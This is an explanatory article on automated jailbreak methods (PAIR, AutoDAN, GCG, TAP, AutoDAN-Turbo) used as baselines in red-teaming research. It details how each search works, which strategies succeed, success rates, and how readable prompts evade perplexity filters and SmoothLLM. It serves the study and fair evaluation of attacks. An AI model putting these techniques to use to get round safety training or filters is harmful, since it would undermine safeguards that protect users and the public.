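# PAIR, AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer as baselines for judging new jailbreak attacks on language models

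## What is an automated jailbreak method, and why does a new attack need a baseline?

An automated jailbreak method is an algorithm that searches for wording that gets a language model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. Researchers use such methods to test the safety training of ChatGPT, Llama and other models, a practice known as red teaming. PAIR, AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer are three such methods, all of which date from 2023 and work with text alone. Papers that propose a new attack often report that it succeeds more often than at least one of them, because a success rate means little by itself. An attack that works on 60% of requests may be strong, or the requests may be ones the model would have answered anyway.

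### Safety training, refusals and jailbreaks

A language model learns to write by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text, some of it harmful. Developers therefore follow this with safety training, in which they show the model requests for help with crime, violence and the like and reward it for declining. The model learns to refuse, usually with a short apology and a statement that it cannot help. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI call this a hard refusal. They consider it a weakness that this training teaches the model to react to a question's apparent intent. For example, OpenAI's o3 model refused a bluntly worded question about setting off pyrotechnics from a distance, but fully answered a neutral, technical request for the same information.

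With GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI moved to a training method that Yuan and colleagues call safe-completions. Grading models give each response a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and training rewards the product h × s. An unsafe response gets no reward however helpful it is, but a reasoned refusal that offers safer alternatives can get a substantial one. Plain refusal remains the usual starting point. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes training models to refuse as the most common traditional approach, with a growing line of work on answers that are both safe and informative.

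A jailbreak gets round this training. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, define it as an attempt to draw an on-topic response to a forbidden prompt P by submitting a modified prompt P′. They suggest two reasons this works. First, developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse some requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. Second, general training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may be able to read a request in an unusual encoding without having learned to refuse it in that form.

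### What an experiment consists of

Every jailbreak experiment has four parts. The request is the harmful question or task. The attack turns the request into a prompt. The target model responds to the prompt. The judge, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, decides whether the response counts as a success. Two judges can disagree about the same response. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) define the attacker's task as finding a prompt P for which JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True, where LLM(P) is the target's response and G is the request.

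The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests for which the judge counts the attack as successful. Suppose an attack writes one prompt for each of ten requests, the target responds once to each prompt, and the judge counts four of the responses as successes. The one-shot ASR is 4/10, or 40%. If the researcher instead sends each prompt five times and counts a request as a success when any of its five responses passes, three more requests might succeed on a later try. The ASR would then rise to 70% with the same prompts and the same target. This is called best-of-K success, here with K = 5. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call the term "attack success rate" misleading because the rate counts requests and not individual attacks.

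Three test sets recur as sources of requests:

- AdvBench, from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, has 500 harmful instructions by its makers' description, though later work counts 520.
- JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests in ten categories, each with a harmless counterpart on the same topic to show whether a model refuses too much.
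- HarmBench, from Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, has 510 requests, of which 400 are text and 110 come with an image. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) gives its main purpose as measuring how robustly a model refuses under attack.

Attacks differ in how much access they need to the target model. A white-box attack uses the model's weights, or the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In practice, this mostly limits it to models the attacker can download. A black-box attack uses only the text the model returns, so it can run against a commercial chatbot.

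An attacker can still use a white-box method against a closed model through a transfer attack. The attacker runs the search on another model, then sends the finished prompt to the target and hopes it works there too. In a direct attack, the search runs on the target itself.

Methods also differ in what the search produces. Some write a separate prompt for every request. Others produce a template, a reusable text with a slot for any request. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *GPTFUZZER*, use "jailbreak prompt" only for the template with the request already inserted. A template takes one search and can then be reused for many requests, while a prompt made for a single request needs a new search each time but can be worded to suit that request closely.

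### Hand-written prompts, GCG and the gap between them

At the start of 2023, ChatGPT users wrote most jailbreaks by hand and shared them online. Many of these prompts asked the model to play a character without restrictions, and the best-known family was called DAN, for "Do Anything Now". The prompts read as ordinary prose, but they took skill and time to write and could stop working when the model was updated. Yu and colleagues show a template that worked on an older version of GPT-3.5 but failed on an updated one until they added more text at the beginning.

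Zou and colleagues automated the search in July 2023 with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which adds a suffix to the request, 20 tokens long in their main experiments. GCG looks for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its response by agreeing, on the theory that it will then probably carry on. It does this by minimising the loss L = −log p(y | x), where x is the request with its suffix and y is an affirmative opening that repeats the request. At each step, the program uses a gradient to estimate how far each possible replacement token would lower the loss. It lists the 256 most promising replacements for every position in the suffix, draws 512 single-token changes from those lists at random, computes the exact loss for each, and keeps the best. It runs for 500 steps.

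The program can also tune a single suffix on many requests at once. One suffix tuned on 25 requests against Llama-2-7B-Chat, a downloadable model from Meta, succeeded on 84% of 100 other requests.

GCG needed about 256,000 queries for a single request (500 steps of 512 candidates each), and its suffixes were gibberish. A perplexity filter, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model, could easily detect them. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier studies in which this simple defence completely defeated the attack.

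In 2023, a researcher could write readable prompts by hand or generate unreadable ones by machine. The three methods tried to generate readable prompts automatically. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, in which a second language model writes and revises the prompts. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to produce variants of a hand-written prompt, and GPTFuzzer mutates a pool of hand-written templates.

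### What each baseline can show

A baseline is the method or condition against which a researcher compares a new attack. The simplest is the unmodified request, sent once, which can support the claim that the attack, and not the request itself, caused the harmful response. Zou and colleagues included this baseline when they transferred GCG suffixes to closed models. Of 388 unmodified requests, 1.8% succeeded on GPT-3.5 and 8.0% on GPT-4. With the better of two suffixes from the downloadable Vicuna models, the rates rose to 34.3% and 34.5%, so the suffixes clearly had an effect.

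The plain request did much better in an evaluation of 17 jailbreak methods by Chu and colleagues, who reported one-shot baseline rates between 31% and 52%, depending on the target. This seems to be partly because many of their 160 requests were not really harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten about political activities and found that only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy. A high ASR on such a set is therefore weak evidence that an attack is effective.

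Many attacks send several prompts per request and need only one to work. Trying the plain request once is too weak a baseline for these attacks. They should be compared with a repeated-sampling baseline, which sends the unmodified request as many times as the attack may query the target. Beating this baseline can support the claim that the rewriting helps beyond the extra tries. If a request succeeds with probability p on one try, it succeeds at least once in K independent tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. For example, a request that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries.

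Chouldechova and colleagues tried this on the 160 requests from Chu's evaluation, with Llama 2 7B Chat as the target. Chu's one-shot baseline for that model was 31%, while trying each plain request fifty times gave 83%. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88%, also with roughly fifty tries, and most of the others had stayed below 60%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges and the 83% depended on a very high temperature, the setting that controls how random each response is. Still, the burden of proof now seems to lie with anyone who reports a best-of-K result without this baseline.

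The third option is an earlier attack, a role that PAIR, AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer now play. Only this baseline can support the claim that a new method improves on earlier ones, and only if both attacks use the same requests, target, judge and query budget. Early papers rarely kept these the same. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier work, and in their survey GCG was the only method that the papers introducing PAIR, AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer all included in their comparisons. They also found that the length of the target's response, which nobody had standardised, could alone change the ASR by up to 30%. A researcher therefore has to rerun the earlier attack instead of copying its published score.

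Even then, the choice of baseline matters. Chao and colleagues, in the PAIR paper, compared their method with ten popular jailbreak templates but conceded that the comparison was "not necessarily" fair, since people had written the templates and they had picked the most successful ones. Well-known attacks also become less effective as developers respond to them. Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Safety of GPT-4o*, tested six jailbreak templates from the internet on two OpenAI models and recorded an average ASR of 0.0%, lower than for the plain requests. A new attack could have beaten those templates and still done worse than no attack, which is a good reason to report results for the unmodified requests alongside those for any earlier method.

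### Text-only baselines for attacks that use images

Some models accept pictures as well as text, and some attacks hide the request in a picture or add carefully computed noise to one. These attacks are meant to get past safety training that stops text requests. To test whether the picture helps, a researcher needs to know how well text alone works on the same model. Researchers therefore use text-only methods, along with the plain request in text, as baselines for image attacks.

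Chen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Red Teaming GPT-4V*, compared jailbreak attacks with a baseline of asking the plain question, using 1,445 harmful questions. For text, they transferred GCG and AutoDAN prompts from smaller open models to GPT-4. The plain question succeeded 0.68% of the time, GCG at most 2.39%, and AutoDAN at most 0.07%. For images, they used FigStep, which puts the request as text inside a picture, and two noise attacks. On GPT-4V, FigStep succeeded 0.07% of the time, about one question in the whole set, and the noise attacks never succeeded. On the open model Fuyu, one of the noise attacks scored 6.75%, compared with 8.66% for the baseline. The text and image attacks ran on different versions of GPT-4, so the gap between GCG and FigStep may be partly due to the version.

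Ying and colleagues got more mixed results on GPT-4o, which also served as the judge. For requests about illegal activities, the plain text succeeded 48% of the time and the FigStep version 22%. For fraud, plain text succeeded 12% of the time and FigStep 48%. They conclude that the image attacks they tested are largely ineffective and suspect that OpenAI had added defences against them, but the fraud result does not fit well with such a general conclusion. FigStep can be compared directly with the plain requests, because both used the same questions, but not with the text attacks, which ran on AdvBench.

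## How does PAIR work, and what did its authors find?

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) is a black-box attack in which a second language model, the attacker model, writes a prompt, reads the target's response and tries again. Chao and colleagues released PAIR in October 2023 and had changed most of its settings by July 2024, so a PAIR score means little unless the reader knows which settings produced it.

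### The loop

For each request, PAIR repeats four steps:

1. The attacker model writes a candidate prompt.
2. The target model responds to it.
3. The judge reads the prompt and the response and returns a score S, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
4. If S = 1, the search stops and returns the prompt. If S = 0, the program adds the prompt, the response and the score to the attacker's conversation, and the attacker writes a new prompt.

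The attacker works in one continuing conversation, so it can draw on every earlier attempt, but the target receives each prompt in a new conversation. A successful prompt therefore works as a single message, without any build-up, and a researcher can try it on other models.

Before the loop starts, the attacker receives fixed instructions that describe the task, the request and a persuasive strategy. Chao and colleagues wrote one set of instructions for each of three strategies (role-playing, logical appeal and authority endorsement), with a few examples and an explanation of why they might work. The attacker must reply in a fixed format, with a short assessment of how to improve on the last attempt followed by the new prompt. The assessment is a form of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in text before giving its answer.

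The score gives the attacker very little information. Because the loop stops at the first 1, every score in the attacker's history is a 0, whether the response was a near miss or a flat refusal. The attacker can learn only from the wording of the responses. Scores in the 2023 version were more informative because the judge, GPT-4, rated each response from 1 to 10, with only a 10 counting as a success.

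### Streams, depth and the query budget

One run of the loop is called a stream. PAIR runs N streams for each request, and each stream can send at most K prompts, a limit known as its depth. The query budget is therefore N × K, or 90 queries with the 2024 defaults of N = 30 and K = 3, though a search that succeeds early uses fewer.

With these defaults, a stream consists of one original attempt and at most two revisions. Chao and colleagues found that many short streams worked better than a few long ones. Three streams of depth 30 would use the same 90 queries, and would suit a target that can be jailbroken only after many revisions.

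PAIR's success rate is a best-of-K rate as defined in the previous section, because an attack counts as successful if any of up to 90 tries succeeds. PAIR uses K differently, for the number of tries within one stream.

### Results of the July 2024 version

Chao and colleagues tested PAIR on the 100 requests of JailbreakBench. The attacker was Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, a downloadable model from Mistral AI, run at temperature 1 so that its prompts would vary. The judge was Llama Guard, a downloadable safety classifier from Meta, which they chose from six candidates for its low false positive rate. The targets wrote 150 tokens per response at temperature 0, which leaves almost no randomness, so nearly all the variety in the search came from the attacker.

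They also ran GCG on the two downloadable targets, and their ten hand-written templates on all seven.

| Target | PAIR, success | PAIR, queries per success | GCG, success | Templates, average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 88% | 10.0 | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 56.0 | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 | n/a | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | n/a | 3% |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 | n/a | 0% |
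| Claude 2.1 | 0% | n/a | n/a | 0% |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | n/a | 17% |

PAIR did at least as well as the alternatives on every target, but the comparison with the templates is uneven because PAIR could send up to 90 prompts per request, while each template supplies only one. Chao and colleagues attribute the low scores on Llama 2 and the Claude models to extensive safety training. Llama 2 also ran with Meta's default system prompt, which tells the model to avoid harmful content, while the GPT models had a one-line system prompt that didn't mention safety.

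These results are for models from 2023 and early 2024. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) recorded 39% for PAIR on GPT-4.1-mini and 2% on Claude Haiku 5.5, both more recent models, counting only the first ten queries.

The "queries per success" figures leave out every request on which PAIR failed. On GPT-4, PAIR averaged 23.7 queries per success but failed on 52 of the 100 requests. If each failure used the full 90 queries, the average over all requests was about 58. That average is more useful for planning a run of PAIR on a new set of requests.

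PAIR was nevertheless much faster than GCG. A successful search against Vicuna took 34 seconds on average and cost about three cents, while GCG took 1.8 hours on a data-centre graphics processor.

Chao and colleagues also tested whether PAIR's readable prompts were harder to block than GCG's. On Vicuna, a perplexity filter cut PAIR's success rate only from 88% to 81%, but cut GCG's from 56% to 3%. The filter worked better against PAIR on GPT-3.5, where the success rate fell from 51% to 17%. SmoothLLM, a defence that makes several randomly altered copies of each prompt, reduced PAIR's success rate to 39% on Vicuna and 25% on GPT-4. In all these tests, the researchers generated the prompts against an undefended model and applied the defence only to the finished prompts. An attacker who ran PAIR directly against the defended model might do better.

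Finally, they tested whether PAIR's prompts transferred to other models. Of the prompts that had worked on GPT-4, 71% also worked on Vicuna, 65% on GPT-3.5 and 44% on Gemini, but at most 2% on Llama 2 or either Claude model. Of the prompts PAIR found on Vicuna, 27% worked on GPT-4, compared with 4% of GCG's. GCG did slightly better on GPT-3.5, at 57% to PAIR's 52%.

### Which parts of PAIR matter

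Chao and colleagues changed one component at a time, with Vicuna as the target, and found that the choice of attacker made a large difference. PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests with Mixtral as the attacker, 78% with Vicuna and 69% with GPT-3.5. The average number of queries per success was 10.0, 20.0 and 28.6, respectively. GPT-3.5 was the largest of the three by their count, so size does not explain the order. They suggest that its safety training made it less likely to write attacks. It also followed the required format less reliably, because the researchers could write the start of an open model's reply but not of GPT-3.5's.

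The choice of attacker model can matter much more on a harder target. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) reports that PAIR's success rate against Llama 3 8B was 20% with Vicuna as the attacker and 66% with Mixtral. A researcher who runs PAIR with a weak attacker may therefore beat it easily without having a better method.

Removing the examples from the attacker's instructions lowered success from 93% to 76%, and the prompts became more direct and less inventive. Removing the written assessment lowered success to 87%. The same attacker and target score 88% rather than 93% everywhere else in the paper, and the paper does not explain the difference. If two runs of one configuration can differ by five points, a six-point drop is weak evidence that the assessment helps. The 17-point drop from removing the examples is more convincing.

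Role-playing alone produced 82 of the 88 successes on Vicuna, and authority endorsement was usually the least effective of the three strategies. This ranking does not seem to hold in general. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) used a different attacker and two other small targets, and authority endorsement came first on both.

### Refinement or repeated sampling?

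Chao and colleagues let PAIR's streams run to a depth of 12 and found that successes were most likely on the first or second prompt, with diminishing returns after that. At depths above 50, performance fell because the attacker got stuck repeating itself. These results cast doubt on their claim that PAIR "critically relies on the back-and-forth conversational interaction" between attacker and target.

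When a stream succeeds on its first prompt, feedback has played no part, because the attacker model has not yet received a response. By the second prompt, it has received only one. Much of PAIR's success therefore seems to come from sampling many different prompts from a capable model. But early successes do not prove that refinement is useless. Independent attempts would also produce fewer successes over time, because the easy requests succeed first.

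A better test is to compare refinement with fresh starts at the same number of queries, and the results of Maple and colleagues allow a small version of this. They ran single streams on 100 HarmBench requests, using each strategy in turn. On Mistral 7B, a stream of one first prompt and two revisions succeeded on 59% of requests, averaged over the strategies. Three first prompts, one from each strategy, succeeded on 48%. On the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, the figures were 67% and 66%.

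The success rates for fresh starts are about what three independent tries would produce. A single first prompt succeeded 20% of the time on Mistral and 31% on Qwen, so the formula 1 − (1 − p)³ gives expected rates of 49% and 68%. Refinement added about eleven points on one model and almost nothing on the other. The comparison may slightly favor fresh starts, which could use three strategies while each stream had one. It also covers only two small models and a budget of three queries.

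Sabbaghi and colleagues extended PAIR from three prompts per stream to 15, with Mixtral attacking Llama 2. Only two successes, 11% of the total, came after the third prompt, compared with 37% for their own method. Their method ranks prompts by how probable they make an agreeable opening to the target's reply, the same quantity that GCG optimises, so it can rank even failed prompts by how close they came. This suggests that PAIR's weakness is its feedback and that longer searches can help when the feedback is better. They also noticed that after a few refusals, PAIR's attacker tends to drift from the original request towards something the target will answer.

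Comparing 30 streams of three prompts with 90 streams of one would directly test whether PAIR, at its default budget, works mainly by sampling or by learning from refusals. Until someone runs this comparison on a given target, it is safer to treat PAIR as a sampling method with a short revision stage.

Running 30 separate streams adds less variety than one might expect. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) found that many first prompts followed nearly identical strategies, probably because every stream starts from the same conversation history. In the paper's runs, which used Vicuna as the attacker, most prompts also wandered off the topic of the request.

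Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) extends PAIR by having the attacker write several revisions of each prompt, four in the experiments, so that the search branches. An evaluator model removes off-topic revisions before they reach the target, and after each round TAP keeps only the ten prompts whose responses scored highest.

On 50 AdvBench requests, TAP succeeded against GPT-4 90% of the time with an average of 28.8 queries, compared with 60% and 39.6 queries for PAIR. These averages include failed requests. TAP was allowed up to 400 queries per request, far more than PAIR, though it rarely came close to that limit. Most of the improvement seems to come from branching. On GPT-4 Turbo, the full version of TAP succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 72% without the off-topic filter and 48% without branching, which is only slightly above PAIR's 44%.

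### More than one PAIR

The October 2023 version used the same loop with a different attacker, judge, test set and budget.

| | October 2023 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Vicuna 13B | Mixtral 8x7B |
| Judge | GPT-4, rating from 1 to 10 | Llama Guard, safe or unsafe |
| Requests | 50 from AdvBench | 100 from JailbreakBench |
| Query budget | 60 (20 streams of 3) | 90 (30 streams of 3) |
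| Success on Vicuna | 100% | 88% |
| Success on GPT-4 | 62% | 48% |
| Success on Llama 2 | 10% | 4% |

Mehrotra and colleagues re-ran PAIR with its original settings. It never succeeded on Llama 2 and used 60.0 queries per request, which was its full budget.

The later version has a stronger attacker and a larger budget, but its success rates on these three targets are lower. The new requests and judge are the likely reasons, although OpenAI may also have changed GPT-4 in the meantime. The success rate of GCG, which has no attacker model, fell much further on Llama 2, from 54% on the AdvBench requests to 2% on JailbreakBench. GCG was well ahead of PAIR on that model under the first set-up and slightly behind it under the second.

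The "twenty queries" in the paper's title also fits the older AdvBench results better than the JailbreakBench ones. PAIR averaged fewer than twenty queries per success on five of the seven targets on AdvBench, but only on Vicuna and Claude Instant on JailbreakBench, and the Claude Instant average comes from just three successes. The paper's claim that PAIR is more than 250 times as efficient as GCG also seems to date from the first version. The AdvBench results list 5,120 queries for GCG, which is 256 times twenty, while the JailbreakBench results list about 256,000.

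Later researchers have added their own configurations. Maple and colleagues argue that PAIR is a family of attacks that one success rate cannot represent. They varied only the strategy and the depth, using a single stream each time, and the success rate on Mistral 7B ranged from 17% to 69%.

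## How does AutoDAN work, and when can it be run at all?

AutoDAN starts from a human-written jailbreak prompt and improves it with a genetic algorithm, a form of guided trial and error. The search relies on the target's token probabilities, which users of most closed models cannot see, so researchers can use AutoDAN against those models only as a transfer attack. The name can also cause confusion, because other attacks with very different results share it.

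### Genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm searches for solutions by imitating natural selection. It suits problems where it is easy to measure how good a candidate solution is but hard to work out how to improve it. The program starts with a collection of candidates (the population) and gives each one a score (its fitness). It then selects parents, favouring those with high fitness, and combines pairs of them so that each child has parts of both (crossover). It also makes small random changes (mutations) to a few of the children. The program scores the new population and repeats the cycle until a candidate is good enough or time runs out.

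Crossover can combine good parts of different candidates, and mutation adds material that the starting population lacked. The main danger is that the population fills up with near copies of one fairly good candidate. Crossing near copies changes very little, so the search stalls. A varied starting population helps prevent this, as does giving weaker candidates some chance of becoming parents.

### How AutoDAN searches

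AutoDAN runs a separate search over candidate prompts for each request. Liu and colleagues create the starting population by having GPT-4 rewrite one hand-written DAN prompt many times, keeping its logic and roughly its length but varying its wording.

The fitness of a prompt is the log-probability that the target begins its response by agreeing:

S = log p(y | x)

This is GCG's loss with the sign reversed, where y is the same affirmative opening and x is now the prompt together with the request. S is a log probability, so it is never above 0, and a score closer to 0 is better. Unlike PAIR's judge, this score can distinguish between failed prompts. If one prompt gives the affirmative opening a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a thousand, the target will almost certainly refuse both, but the search will favour the second.

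The best 10% of prompts, the elites, pass into the next generation unchanged, so the best score never gets worse. To fill the remaining places, the program draws parents at random with probabilities given by the softmax function:

P(i) = exp(S(i)) / Σ exp(S(j))

Suppose three prompts have fitness scores S of −1.0, −1.5 and −3.0. Their exponentials are 0.368, 0.223 and 0.050, and dividing each by their total, 0.641, gives selection chances of about 57%, 35% and 8%. Since S is a logarithm, exp(S) is the probability of the agreeing opening, so a prompt that makes this opening twice as likely is twice as likely to become a parent.

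Each pair of parent prompts has a 50% chance of exchanging sentences. If they do, the program cuts both prompts at up to five points and decides at random, for each stretch of text, which child receives which parent's version. Each resulting prompt then has a 1% chance of mutation, in which GPT-4 rewrites it again.

The procedure described so far is AutoDAN-GA, the simpler version of the method. The full version, AutoDAN-HGA (for "hierarchical genetic algorithm"), also changes individual words. It scores each word by the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, ignoring common words and proper nouns. It then averages this figure with the word's previous score to smooth out fluctuations, a technique called momentum. For example, a word that appears in two prompts with scores of −1.0 and −3.0 has a current average of −2.0. If its previous score was −1.5, its new score is −1.75. The program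 then replaces words in other prompts with high-scoring near-synonyms, and does five rounds of this for every round of sentence exchange. The scoring is crude because a word's score also reflects the effect of everything else in its prompt. Even so, it seems to help the search keep improving. In an example run, AutoDAN-GA soon stopped improving while AutoDAN-HGA continued.

The search stops when the target's response contains no phrase from a list of refusals, or after 100 iterations. Liu and colleagues use the same kind of keyword matching for their main measure of success, so the search stops as soon as it gets a response that this measure would count as a success. They gave GCG the same stopping rule, so the comparison between the two methods is fair in this respect.

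### The original results

Liu and colleagues tested AutoDAN on the 520 requests of AdvBench, with three downloadable models as targets. By keyword matching, the success rates were:

| | Vicuna 7B | Guanaco 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written DAN prompt | 34% | 36% | 2% |
| GCG | 97% | 98% | 45% |
| AutoDAN-GA | 97% | 98% | 56% |
| AutoDAN-HGA | 98% | 98% | 61% |

AutoDAN improved greatly on its starting prompt, but Vicuna and Guanaco were too easy to jailbreak to show whether it was stronger than GCG. The researchers also used GPT-4 to judge whether each response essentially answered the request. By this measure, GCG scored 98% on Guanaco and AutoDAN-HGA 94%, while on Llama 2 AutoDAN-HGA scored 66% and GCG 43%. The evidence that AutoDAN is the stronger attack therefore comes mainly from Llama 2.

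That model ran without a system prompt, and Liu and colleagues concede that their search does poorly against Llama 2 when it has a robust system prompt. Later scores on Llama 2 are much lower. *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reproduces HarmBench results in which AutoDAN scored 66% on Vicuna 7B but only 0.5% on Llama 2 7B, where the plain request scored 0.8%. *SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026) recorded 9% for AutoDAN-GA on the larger Llama 2 13B. These tests used different judges, and HarmBench also used different requests, so the cause of the drop is unclear. But AutoDAN evidently cannot be expected to score 61% on Llama 2 in general.

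There is stronger evidence that AutoDAN's prompts are harder to filter. On Vicuna, they had an average perplexity of 46, compared with 23 for the DAN prompt and 1,532 for GCG. A perplexity filter had no effect on AutoDAN's success rate but cut GCG's from 97% to 39% on Vicuna and from 45% to zero on Llama 2.

AutoDAN's prompts can also serve as templates to some extent. When Liu and colleagues reused the prompt from one search with the next 20 requests in the set, it succeeded 81% of the time on Vicuna and 28% on Llama 2. GCG's suffixes succeeded 31% and 13% of the time, respectively.

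### How much the starting prompt contributes

Liu and colleagues tested which parts of AutoDAN matter by starting with a stripped-down version and adding one component at a time, with Llama 2 as the target.

| Version | Success on Llama 2 | Time per request |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm without the DAN prompt | 27% | 838 seconds |
| Starting from the DAN prompt | 42% | 767 seconds |
| With GPT-4 rewriting instead of synonym replacement | 56% | 723 seconds |
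| With word scoring (AutoDAN-HGA) | 61% | 715 seconds |

The DAN prompt added about 14 percentage points and shortened the search. Since it succeeded only 2% of the time by itself, most of AutoDAN's success on this model must come from the search. However, the version without DAN started from a prompt of similar length that told the model to act as an assistant that answers every query, which is itself a mild jailbreak attempt. The 27% therefore probably overstates what the search could do without human help. The measured contributions might also have been different if the researchers had added the components in another order.

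GPT-4's rewriting contributed about as much as the DAN prompt. Most of this benefit probably comes from the starting population, because later mutations are rare. In a separate test on 100 requests, creating the starting population with dictionary synonyms instead of GPT-4 lowered AutoDAN-GA's success rate from 51% to 33%.

A description of an AutoDAN baseline is therefore incomplete unless it states which prompt the search started from, which model rewrote the prompts and how long the search ran. *CRaFT* (2026), for example, describes a run of HarmBench's implementation with a population of 16 and Mistral 7B in place of GPT-4. A weaker rewriting model may well produce a less varied population and a lower score.

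AutoDAN starts its search from the DAN prompt, which dates from 2022, and developers have had years to train their models against it. If AutoDAN fails on a recent model, that may be because the model recognises DAN-style prompts rather than because genetic search is a poor method. Repeating the search from a newer jailbreak prompt would help show which explanation is right.

AutoDAN's results depend just as much on how long it runs. Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute*, allowed it two minutes per request on one graphics processor. It succeeded on 24% of requests against Vicuna 7B, compared with 98% in the original AutoDAN paper, and cost $10.25 in GPT-4 fees for 50 requests. They acknowledge that a fair comparison with their own attack is "not quite feasible" because AutoDAN relies on GPT-4.

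### What the search needs from the target

To calculate a prompt's fitness, the program gives the target model the prompt followed by the agreeing opening, then reads the probability the model assigns to each token of that opening. A service that returns only text doesn't provide these probabilities. Getting probabilities for the tokens the model wrote would not normally be enough either, because the model would usually not write that opening. This is why HarmBench reports AutoDAN scores for all 21 downloadable models but none for the eight GPT, Claude and Gemini models.

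AutoDAN needs less access than GCG because it uses token probabilities but no gradients. Researchers disagree about how to classify it. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) lists it as white-box, *CRaFT* calls it gray-box, and both Sadasivan and colleagues and Rajput and Subramanyam group it with black-box attacks. Yet *Fragility* calls another attack gray-box because it uses token probabilities without gradients, as AutoDAN does. The black-box label is the most misleading of the three because it suggests that a researcher could run the search directly on a commercial chatbot.

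### Transfer to closed models

Liu and colleagues tested AutoDAN as a transfer attack on two OpenAI models. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, AutoDAN-HGA succeeded 71% of the time with prompts optimized on Vicuna and 66% with prompts optimized on Llama 2. GCG's success rates were 7% and 17% respectively, and the original DAN prompt's was 0.4%. On GPT-4-0613, AutoDAN-GA succeeded on five of 520 requests and AutoDAN-HGA on four, or about 1% each.

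AutoDAN can score poorly when its prompts are transferred to a model and still succeed when it searches on that model directly. Prompts from Vicuna succeeded only 6% of the time on Llama 2, while a search on Llama 2 itself reached 61%. Liu and colleagues say that their main goal was to test models in the white-box setting, not to produce prompts that transfer. If a new black-box attack beats AutoDAN on GPT-4, the new attack had access to GPT-4's responses, while AutoDAN's prompts were tuned for a different model. The comparison is useful to someone who can attack only closed models, but it is weak evidence about which search method is better. AutoDAN's wording can also hurt transfer, since users wrote DAN for ChatGPT and a prompt that names ChatGPT may work poorly on another company's model.

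Treating every method as a transfer attack can make the comparison more even. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports such a test, in which each method produced its prompts on the downloadable model Qwen3-8B. AutoDAN's prompts succeeded 16.0% of the time on OpenAI's o4-mini and 14.7% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 18.7% and 27.3% for PAIR and less than 3% for GCG. PAIR did not need this restriction, since it could have attacked both closed models directly.

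### Other methods called AutoDAN

*AutoDAN: Interpretable Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a second attack called AutoDAN, which resembles GCG more than the genetic search. It adds a suffix to the request, but writes the suffix from left to right, one token at a time, and needs no hand-written prompt to start from.

For each new token, the program uses a gradient to pick out promising candidates. It then scores each candidate t exactly:

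score = w × log p(y | x, t) + log p(t | x)

Here x is the request with the suffix so far, y is again a response opening that agrees to the request, and the weight w is 100. The first term rewards tokens that make y more likely, and the second rewards tokens that follow naturally from the text. The second term dominates when grammar allows only one or two continuations, which keeps the suffix readable, while the first term determines the choice when many words would fit.

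On Vicuna, the suffixes had an average perplexity of 12, well below the median of 126 for ordinary user prompts. They also transferred better to GPT-4 than the prompts from the genetic search did. With suffixes from Vicuna, Zhu and colleagues recorded success rates of 59% on GPT-3.5 and 29% on GPT-4, counting only responses that also got past the content filters of Microsoft's Azure service.

AutoDAN-Turbo, from 2024, has the same lead author as the genetic search but works differently. As in PAIR, an attacker model writes prompts and another model scores the target's responses. When one prompt scores higher than another, a third model describes what made the difference, and the program saves this description as a strategy, filed under the response that the weaker prompt received. If the target later gives a similar response, the program retrieves the strategies that helped before and passes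 them to the attacker. AutoDAN-Turbo needs only the target's text responses, so it can attack closed models directly.

Building the library takes many attempts. After a warm-up on 50 requests, Liu, Li and colleagues ran the attack through the 400 text requests of HarmBench five times, with up to 150 attempts per request each time, or as many as 300,000 attempts across the five runs. They then froze the library and measured success on the same 400 requests, again with up to 150 attempts each. The best version averaged 58% across eight targets and reached 88.5% on GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 23% and 32% for PAIR. Building the library on the test requests could have inflated these results, but the success rate fell by less than 4% on requests from other sets, so the strategies seem to generalise. The researchers say they gave the other methods the same total number of iterations.

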